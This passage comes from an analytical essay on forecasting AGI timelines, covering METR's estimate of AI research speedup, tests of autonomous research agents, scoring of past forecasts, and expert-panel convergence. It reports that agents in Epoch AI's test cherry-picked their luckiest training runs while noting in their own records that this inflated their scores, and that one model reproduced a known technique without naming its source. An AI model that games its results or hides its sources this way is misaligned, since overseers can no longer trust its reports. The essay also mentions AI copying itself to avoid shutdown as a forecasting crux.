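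In November the team used METR's figures to infer that AI had sped up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Roughly the same number results if the pace has risen 1.9 times and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, since 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 is 1.72. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that even the most aggressive version of the team's own model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They looked for the reason but reached no strong conclusion.

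They then estimated when the SAR would arrive in several ways:

| Method | What it assumes | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Extending research taste | AI's skill at choosing experiments keeps rising at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Extending labour uplift | Self-reported gains keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extending automation levels | Anthropic's graph of how far it has automated its research tasks continues | Late 2027 |
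| Uplift per point on the capabilities index | Each new point keeps adding more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | A software-only singularity happens | Sometime in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, filtered | The model is right, and AI speeds up progress 1.7 times in November 2026 | Median February 2027 |

Most of these methods don't need an explosive feedback loop. The research taste method, for example, gives 2027 even if progress never speeds up. The SAR forecast is therefore more robust than its critics sometimes assume. The forecast of a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 also depends on AI going from the best researchers' level to the top of nearly every other field within months.

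Nearly every method in the table starts from METR's estimate or from figures supplied by Anthropic and its staff, so the six results are not independent evidence for about the same date. If the true value of the number METR estimated were 1.3 instead of 2, most of the dates would move later.

The filtered model also wrongly treats a noisy estimate as certain. The team kept only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026, which were fewer than one in 25 of Kokotajlo's, and dated the SAR from those. A forecaster who had given that speedup a 4% chance, and thought METR's report was ten times as likely if the speedup was real as if it wasn't, should now give it a probability of about 29%. (The factor of ten is invented, and someone who trusts METR more would end up higher.) And when something happens that a model gave so little chance, the model may be wrong,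 in which case its remaining simulations aren't reliable either. When the team also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the dates were later.

In the typical surviving simulation, AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's in September, though this is inferred from the speedup rather than measured. METR's researchers asked models to design evaluations and found none of the results useful.

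### Tests of AI working alone

Two studies from 2026 gave AI agents whole research projects, and the agents did badly in both. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports on Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which tests whether an agent can match a recent human invention it has never seen. The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access to come up with a new technique that beat a strong existing one.

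Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch AI accounted for how much Sol's method slowed training. It seems to have been based on methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest. The best of ten runs of a useless method will typically score about one and a half standard deviations above the average, so a write-up that leaves out the other nine can make noise look like a discovery. The agents wrote in their own records that this would inflate their scores.

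Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the human paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the technique, without mentioning where it came from. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and stopped after several failed experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it still did not match the original result. So besides lacking ideas, the agents had trouble making a known idea work.

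Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had people judge the work instead of using a score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for AI use, more money for processors, and access to the open web. The papers' own authors then reviewed what it wrote.

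The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, then dropped them after testing them on small or made-up datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. AI reviewers warned them about many of the problems the authors later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

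Two papers is a small sample. The authors knew that an AI had written the work, and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan, who both worked on the study, had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's effects will come slowly. Still, the scores were not close, and repeating the test on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

These failures are compatible with METR's finding, because a researcher who picks the question, notices when an approach isn't working and hands the programming to an AI can work much faster even if the AI would be hopeless alone. But the failures count against the claim that AI is about to take over the whole job. How strongly depends on how fast scores rise from here. Owen and Bye think recent models are already far better at this than those of a year ago, and all the agents that attempted the work without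 prior knowledge of the answer are now at least one generation old.

### What a company could still run short of

*Judgment.* Amdahl's law applies to AI researchers too. If deciding what to try and when to stop takes up one hour in twenty and AI can't speed it up, a researcher becomes at most 20 times as productive. In the Cobb-Douglas model, algorithms then improve about 4.5 times as fast (the square root of 20), and overall progress is 2.7 times as fast if algorithms account for half of it. A person who expected AGI in 24 years at the old pace would then expect it in about nine, around 2035, which is much sooner but still well after 2027.

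So the shortest forecasts depend on AI acquiring research judgment soon. Kokotajlo and colleagues could answer that judgment improves with general ability, as most abilities do, and that companies have strong reasons to train it. The companies also have a growing supply of training material, since every experiment their staff run produces a record of a choice and its result. But it can take years to find out whether a choice of research direction was right, so AI may be slow to learn from such choices.

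Computing power could limit how much automated research speeds up progress, because some experiments only give an answer at full scale, and a full-scale training run takes months however clever the researcher. The AI Futures Project accepted part of this objection in August. It changed its model to reflect the fact that a company has to train a new AI before it benefits from better algorithms, which made very fast explosions less likely. But according to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further. Lorica says METR meant over the next year. A limit that takes effect only once AI does most of the research could easily go unnoticed today.

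Models need far more examples than people do to learn a skill, and for many skills nobody has recorded the examples. Erdil made this argument in 2025 about carrying out plans. In Patel's interview, Kokotajlo answers that automated research will soon produce AIs that learn flexibly from all sorts of experience. People learn to drive in a few dozen hours, so learning from little data is possible, but that doesn't mean a year or two of automated research would find out how. Even an AI that learned as fast as a person would need some experience of each job, and automated research that runs only on a company's own computers doesn't provide it.

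The agents in Epoch AI's test oversold their work, so someone had to check all of it before trusting it. A company with thousands of such automated researchers would have a great many dubious results to check. AI reviewers might do much of the checking, since in Kirgis and colleagues' study they found many of the real faults.

It is also unclear whether the loop is visible in real research work. Naam points out that from June to October, the length of task OpenAI's models could reliably complete inside the company grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This counts against the view that progress is already exploding. But METR studied Anthropic, which has not released comparable figures, and the two companies may be progressing at different speeds.

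### How one probability moves a median by nine years

Kokotajlo and Erdil have both thought about these objections for years. Kokotajlo told Patel that AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, though this might slip to 2028 or 2029, and that a dramatic acceleration was more likely than not to follow. Erdil thinks the evidence isn't good enough for that much confidence. He puts the chance of a software-only singularity within three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo puts it at over 50%.

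A simple calculation shows how far this single disagreement can separate two median dates. Imagine two forecasters who agree about everything except the chance of a fast feedback loop. They both think that:

- if the loop happens, AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time from the start of 2027 to the end of 2029;
- if it doesn't, AGI has the same chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived, and that chance is just high enough to give an even chance within 15 years.

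Writing *w* for the probability of the fast loop and *t* for the number of years since the start of 2027, the overall chance that AGI has arrived is:

P(AGI by *t*) = *w* × *t* / 3 + (1 − *w*) × (1 − 2^(−*t*/15)), for the first three years

After that, the fast loop has either happened or not, and the first term stays at *w*. The median is the *t* at which the total reaches 50%. If a forecaster gives the loop 15%, the other 35 points must come from the slow branch. That branch has a weight of 85%, so the probability within it must reach 35/85, or 41%, which takes 11.5 years and puts the median in mid-2038. If a forecaster gives the loop 55%, the total reaches 50% before the fast period ends, and the median is in mid-2029.

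| Chance of a fast loop | AGI by the end of 2029 | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13% | Start of 2042 |
| 10% | 22% | Late 2039 |
| 15% | 26% | Mid-2038 |
| 20% | 30% | Early 2037 |
| 30% | 39% | Spring 2034 |
| 40% | 48% | End of 2030 |
| 55% | 61% | Mid-2029 |

The two forecasters who put the chance of a fast loop at 15% and 55% have medians nine years apart, even though they agree on what would happen with and without the loop. Their probabilities for the end of 2029 also differ widely, at 26% and 61%. Both are high enough to justify preparing now, and Patel writes that Kokotajlo and Erdil agree on this. Asking the two forecasters for the chance of a fast loop would tell a reader more than asking for a date.

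The median date also shifts unevenly as this probability rises. Going from 20% to 40% brings it forward by more than six years, but going from 40% to 55% brings it forward by only about a year and a half. A report like METR's could therefore change one person's median a lot and another's very little, even if both found it equally convincing.

The same calculation can't produce the LEAP experts' dates. In this example, a forecaster who rules out the fast loop completely still gets a median at the start of 2042, eight years before LEAP's 2050 date. That date assumes AGI arrives this century, and without the assumption the panel's date is even later. To get dates that late, a forecaster has to doubt the feedback loop and also expect ordinary progress to take much longer than 15 years.

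## Scoring past forecasts and seeing whether forecasters converge

Nobody can check yet whether a fast feedback loop will happen. But the people who disagree about it have made many other forecasts, and many of those can now be checked, so one way to choose between them is to see who has been right. This is limited evidence, because most of the forecasts were about test scores or revenue, and AGI hasn't arrived.

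### How to score a forecast

A forecast can be scored only if it will clearly turn out true or false by a fixed date. "An AI will reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025" can be scored, but "AI will be smarter than any single human" can't, because people can disagree about what counts as smarter. The forecaster should also give a probability. The Olympiad forecast came true, so someone who thought it 40% likely was much less wrong than someone who thought it 2% likely.

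Two common scores for a yes-or-no question are:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

log score = −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

Here *p* is the probability of "yes", and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower Brier and log scores are better. Someone who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.69.

AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in 2022 AI experts had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. These forecasts look about equally bad by their Brier scores, 0.84 and 0.95. Their log scores, 2.5 and 3.8, are further apart because the log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, with no upper limit. One forecaster quoted in *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection, saw "zero chance" that AI able to do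 all jobs would fail to arrive by the end of 2026. If it does fail to arrive by then, that forecast's log score will be infinite.

A single date is harder to score. Someone whose median is 2054 may have thought 2026 was 10% likely or 0.1% likely.

Nobody has a record of successfully forecasting AGI itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Even if sceptics are right about 2030, the result will do little to show that they are better forecasters. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would agree by 2030 that AGI exists, and AI experts gave 9%. If Bostrom agrees, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 99/91, or about 1.09.

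### Sixty years of predictions

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Both were badly wrong. Both had also seen early programs prove theorems and solve algebra problems, so either their closeness to the field or these narrow successes could explain their short timelines.

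But people remember these two predictions because they failed, and a fair record would also include the forgotten ones. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to assemble such a record by collecting published predictions of human-level AI. They found that many put it 15 to 25 years after the date of writing. That looks like a habit, since twenty years is soon enough to interest readers and far enough away that nobody will hold the author to it.

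The finding is limited because Armstrong and Sotala could only collect published predictions, and people who expected AI in 200 years had little reason to write about it. Clustering also doesn't show that any particular prediction is wrong. Someone who said "twenty years" in 2012 meant 2032, which now looks quite reasonable. Armstrong and Sotala also found that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but AI Impacts pointed out in 2016 that this result came from a spreadsheet error.

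The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, tested a similar idea called Platt's law, that AI is always thirty years away. If forecasters always put AI the same number of years away, their predicted dates should slip by a year every year. AI Impacts had asked researchers about the same 32 milestones in 2016 and 2022, so under Platt's law the dates should have slipped by six years. The median slip was three years. AGI forecasts have since stopped fitting Platt's law. The Metaculus median was 50 years away in 2020, and the latest median, November 2030, is four years away.

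Alexander also found that the 2016 forecasts had been very good. By early 2023, AI had reached six milestones earlier than the median respondent expected, and another six had come late or were overdue. The 2022 forecasts of the same milestones were much worse, with nine coming early and none late. ChatGPT reached five of them three months after the survey ended, though respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years. Respondents also predicted that an AI good enough to win the World Series of Poker would arrive in 2027, though the judges thought a program had reached that level in 2019.

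Most of the respondents in 2022 were new, but AI Impacts surveyed the same kind of researcher and used the same wording. Anyone who had judged the field by its 2016 forecasts would have trusted the 2022 ones, so a few years of accurate forecasts are weak evidence that the next few years' forecasts will be accurate.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

For four months in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity, with rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers. Both groups underestimated AI on the benchmark questions, and superforecasters underestimated it more:

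| What AI achieved | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four questions were independent, we could multiply each column to get the chance each group would have given to all four results together. The experts' figure would be about 65 times the superforecasters'. But the questions were not independent, because the rapid improvement of language models decided all of them. If we count the four results as a single surprise, the experts' figure is about three times the superforecasters'. The fair ratio is somewhere in between, probably nearer three.

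The experts' advantage might also come from a general optimism about technology. The experts who answered climate questions were optimistic too, and it made their forecasts less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. These were not the AI experts, so the results don't show that AI experts are optimists by temperament, but they do show that people who expect their own field to advance quickly will look like good forecasters whenever it does.

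Over all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between the groups. Both did far better than educated members of the public. Neither did better than simply assuming no change or extending the current trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

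*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the 2016 survey, anticipated both parts of this result. It cited a long study in which political experts did worse than crude extrapolation, but gave the regularity of technological trends as a reason to hope that AI would be more predictable.

### Forecasts of 2025 and 2026

Benjamin Todd, who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, has published the most useful scorecard of the past 18 months, and it includes his own misses. Epoch AI scored 421 people who had made forecasts for the end of 2025. The website AI Digest had recruited them, mostly through its newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

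| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (contest programming), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 | Todd |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% | Todd |
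| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | AI Digest group | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| SWE-bench Verified score (fixing real bugs), end of 2025 | AI Digest group | 88% | 80.9% | Epoch AI |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest group | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Epoch AI |
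| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem, end of 2025 | AI Digest group | 2% | About 0.6% | Epoch AI |

Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and contest programming were too low, and those of most LEAP panelists were even lower. On time horizons, Todd expected six hours by the end of 2026, about double what most people expected, and was closer than they were.

Todd gives two reasons for the misses. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether it would stay fast. Todd often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed fast. Second, Todd hadn't fully appreciated how much low scores on an S-shaped curve understate progress. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says the forecasts then improved.

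So a forecaster who extended the recent trend fairly mechanically, while allowing for the S-curve, would have beaten most of the experts. This gives some support to extrapolating METR's chart, but less to relying on experts to spot when a trend is about to break.

### Famous problems in mathematics

The biggest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than a thousand AI researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054. AI solved one, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026, 21 months after the survey. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems, and in November it solved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of all.

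Other forecasters did better, but still not well. Murphy and colleagues found that LEAP's median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Spread evenly over the years, that is about 5% for the first 14 months. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), the median of 17 forecasters was December 2035, though they were forecasting publication in a peer-reviewed journal, which adds a delay.

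In 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, thought world-class AI mathematicians were likely within a year. He was one of the few people to get this right. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd attributes this miss to having expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having a new insight. Many sceptics relied on the same gap when they dismissed high benchmark scores, but in mathematics it turned out to be small. Sceptics can still expect a wide gap in biology or business strategy, because mathematics is the field where a computer can check an insight most easily, but they should no longer say that models can't have new ideas at all.

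### The pace of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains dozens of specific predictions, which makes it easier to grade than most scenarios. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the speed of real progress with the speed in the scenario. If something takes 12 months in the scenario and 16 in reality, the pace is 12/16, or 75%. In February they estimated the overall pace on quantitative measures at about 65%, and by July they had raised the estimate to about 75% because of new data. Todd quotes a later range of 70–90% from the AI Futures Project.

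The scenario ends in late 2027, about 33 months after its publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the same events would take 44 months and end in late 2028. At 65%, they would take 51 months and end in mid-2029.

Progress was slower than in the scenario on some measures and faster on others. The scenario had a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's actual revenue was $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. By September 2026, the leading company, Anthropic, was earning around $65 billion a year, far more than the $38 billion in the scenario.

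Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, and the result depends on choices they made. Averaging across categories of prediction gave 58–66%, while the median of the individual predictions was 84%. METR's time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of one version of their 2025 model but 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. They published the spreadsheet, so critics can redo the calculations.

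They should also have expected a pace below 100%, because they wrote the scenario around their most likely year and their medians were later. The scenario was too fast as a forecast, but it was still closer to what happened than nearly everyone else's.

### Forecasts that were too fast

By contrast, most of the forecasts for 2025 collected in *2025 in AI predictions* overestimated AI. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, which was a year too early. But Marcus correctly predicted that no single system would manage more than four of a list of ten hard tasks that year.

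The difference comes from how people gathered the forecasts. LEAP asks every panelist for a number, including those with unremarkable views. A collection of notable public statements mostly contains statements from people who expect something dramatic, as *2025 in AI predictions* warns. Readers who get their forecasts from social media will conclude that AI is overhyped, while readers of surveys will conclude that it is underestimated, and both can be right about the forecasts they read.

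Company leaders belong partly to the dramatic group. Todd reckons that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months, or one to three times as long. Applying that multiple to Demis Hassabis' forecast of AGI in two to three years gives a range from late 2028 to late 2035. Nobody knows whether the same multiple works for AGI, and it could be much larger. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* pointed out that Amodei was forecasting something like AGI in two to three years and was still saying two to three years 20 months later, which is Platt's law with a shorter horizon.

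Cautious forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Most people expected the same, including Todd, who thought AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so this success is only weak evidence against short timelines.

### From benchmark scores to breadth

Should someone who was right about FrontierMath get more trust about AGI? Only if people with short and long timelines had predicted different scores, and for different reasons. In odds form, Bayes' rule is:

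odds after the result = odds before × P(result if AGI is near) / P(result if AGI is far)

If people expect the same mathematics scores whether AGI is near or far, the fraction is 1 and the result shouldn't change their forecasts. The fraction should be well above 1 for somebody who put AGI in 2050 because they thought machines could never do original mathematics. An economist who chose 2050 because offices and hospitals need so many different skills learns much less from the same result.

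There is little direct evidence on whether people who forecast short-term AI progress accurately also forecast AGI accurately, and what exists is discouraging. In the AI Digest survey, Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level machines after 2030 scored only slightly better than people who expected them sooner, and the difference could easily be chance. Nearly everyone who took the survey had fairly short timelines, though, so it didn't test anyone who expects AGI in 2060.

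The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risk. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the groups were so similar in accuracy that a correlation would have been hard to detect, and only some of the questions were about AI.

The same doubt will soon apply to AI forecasters. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. Researchers still have to find out how quickly that skill declines as questions become less ordinary, and the date of AGI is a highly unusual question.

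Measures of usefulness are closer to measuring breadth of ability than benchmarks are, and forecasts of them have a mixed record. Forecasters underestimated revenue and slightly underestimated the use of AI at work, but were right about GDP and jobs. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models are becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the slower rate people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thought its survey largely supported this, except that revenue had grown faster than either group predicted.

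I would therefore give the recent record substantial weight when judging forecasts of AI's coding and mathematics abilities next year, some weight for forecasts of how soon AI research will speed up, and very little for forecasts of how soon an AI could do every desk job.

### Whether the LEAP panel is converging

If people disagree because they have seen different evidence, they should move closer together as evidence becomes public. LEAP provides a test, because it asked the same question in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026. Panelists estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale invented by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9, and the rise of humans at 10. For people who answered both times, the Forecasting Research Institute reports these averages:

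| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17, mostly because superforecasters changed their forecasts. The gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. Perhaps the public saw less of the news about AI, or didn't care to revise answers they had given nine months earlier.

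The averages don't show how much individual estimates moved in both directions. After nine months in which AI beat most forecasts, 15% of the experts and superforecasters had raised their estimate of AI's importance by more than one level, and 11% had lowered theirs by more than one level. The panel first forecast the date of AGI in the spring, so nobody can say whether LEAP's experts are moving towards the AI Futures Project's view until LEAP repeats that question.

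The 2022 tournament gave people much more chance to persuade each other. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports how the spread of forecasts changed over the tournament's four months. For the date of an "advanced AI" that could pass a long Turing test and several other exams, the spread shrank by 38% among superforecasters and grew by 35% among AI experts. But only nine AI experts answered, so one unusual date could have widened their spread a lot. The final forecasts were 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts.

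Some superforecasters may have agreed on a number without having a settled view. In the tournament, they gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050. In a survey right after it, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, on a definition that required cheap AI to substitute fully for human labour or change the economy just as profoundly. That definition is stricter, but the extra twenty years should have offset at least some of the difference.

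### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together people who disagreed about AI risk and had them look for the source of the disagreement. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which ran in April and May 2023. Eleven participants were worried about AI and eleven were sceptical. The worried participants were all specialists recommended by the project's funder and others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

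The sceptics and the worried participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. Over that time, the worried group's median forecast of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments had not caused these small changes.

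Rosenberg and colleagues think misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Both sides also expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But the worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. So a low estimate of risk doesn't show that someone doubts AGI will arrive.

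The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. Near-term economic effects and most measures of AI's abilities were poor cruxes. Whether others in their own group would change their minds was a better one, which suggests that people on both sides partly defer to their own group.

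This is not unusual among scholars who work with their opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed people who had taken part in such projects in various fields. About 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Information and prior beliefs

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that ideally rational people with the same prior beliefs cannot go on disagreeing once each knows the other's conclusion, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains the result and adds that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. The theorem implies that if people keep disagreeing, they started with different priors, at least one of them isn't reasoning well, or they haven't really shared what they know.

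People who start with different priors can still disagree after seeing a lot of the same evidence. At the end of the project, the median forecast was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% in the sceptical group. These are equivalent to odds of 0.25 and 0.0012, a ratio of 208. When two people agree about how strongly a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis, Bayes' rule multiplies both their odds by the same number, so the ratio stays at 208. Evidence strong enough to raise the sceptic from 0.12% to 20% would raise the worried person from 20% to 98%.

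No single question was likely to bring the two sides' forecasts together, because if both sides had expected some answer to do that, their forecasts would already have been closer.

The participants in this project shared their arguments at length and hardly changed their views, so most of the disagreement probably came from prior beliefs. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the sceptics assumed the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, while the worried group started from what has often happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrives.

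New information can move everyone's AGI date earlier without bringing the dates closer together. METR's report on Anthropic led well-informed people to change their dates within weeks, which suggests that they had been missing information. But Erdil and Barnett worked on the same subject in the same office, and their forecasts stayed decades apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* observes that, across the field, people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

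Forecasters at the extremes have converged somewhat. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each published a distribution for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. By early 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his later and Erdil had moved his earlier, although Kokotajlo has moved his dates earlier since METR's report.

### Toby Ord's case for broad timelines

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that readers should respond to this much lasting disagreement with a broad distribution rather than by picking a side. He would give serious weight both to AGI arriving very soon and to its taking decades.

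Ord's main reason for a wide range of dates is that the people who disagree are intelligent, well informed and from different fields. To hold a narrow range, you have to think it very unlikely that any of them sees the matter more clearly than you do, though an equal would do so half the time.

The other reason is that the forecasters' own distributions are much broader than their reputations suggest. When Ord was writing, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord imagines a policymaker concluding from this that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, which Ord considers a pretty good summary. For AI powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were bad, Ord's own median is 2038, with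 an 80% interval from three to a hundred years away.

A simple way to follow this advice is to average other people's probabilities. The midpoint of the AI Futures Project's range for the end of 2027 is 50%, and the LEAP experts' figures imply about 3%. If we ignore the differences between their definitions and weight them equally, the average is roughly a quarter. Neither side believes that number, but someone who can't tell which side is right has good reason to use it.

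The weak point of averaging the forecasts is giving each one equal weight. Forecasters who underestimated AI for several years arguably deserve less weight now, and if weights depended on how accurately people forecast the tournament's four benchmarks, superforecasters would get almost none. But accuracy in forecasting benchmarks has not been shown to carry over to forecasting AGI, so a modest adjustment seems more sensible than a drastic one. Many of the forecasters have also learned from each other, so their forecasts aren't independent.

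A forecast can also lose points under the log score by being too broad. For example, one forecaster might put 90% on the three years from 2027 to 2029 and spread the other 10% evenly over the following 47 years, while another gives 2% to each of the 50 years. If AGI arrives in 2028, the narrow forecaster had given that year 30%, 15 times as much as the broad one. If it arrives in 2040, the broad forecaster had given that year about nine times as much as the narrow one. On average, the narrow forecast scores better if the true chance of arrival by the end of 2029 is above about 45%. Ord's advice is therefore right except for people who have strong evidence of early arrival.

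Ord also worries that when a famous date passes, most people will feel entitled to complain that the event hasn't happened, whatever probability the forecaster gave it. He expects some of this in 2027, because so many people heard of *AI 2027* as a prediction. Kokotajlo's distribution at the time gave a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still. Under that distribution, a government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being unprepared.
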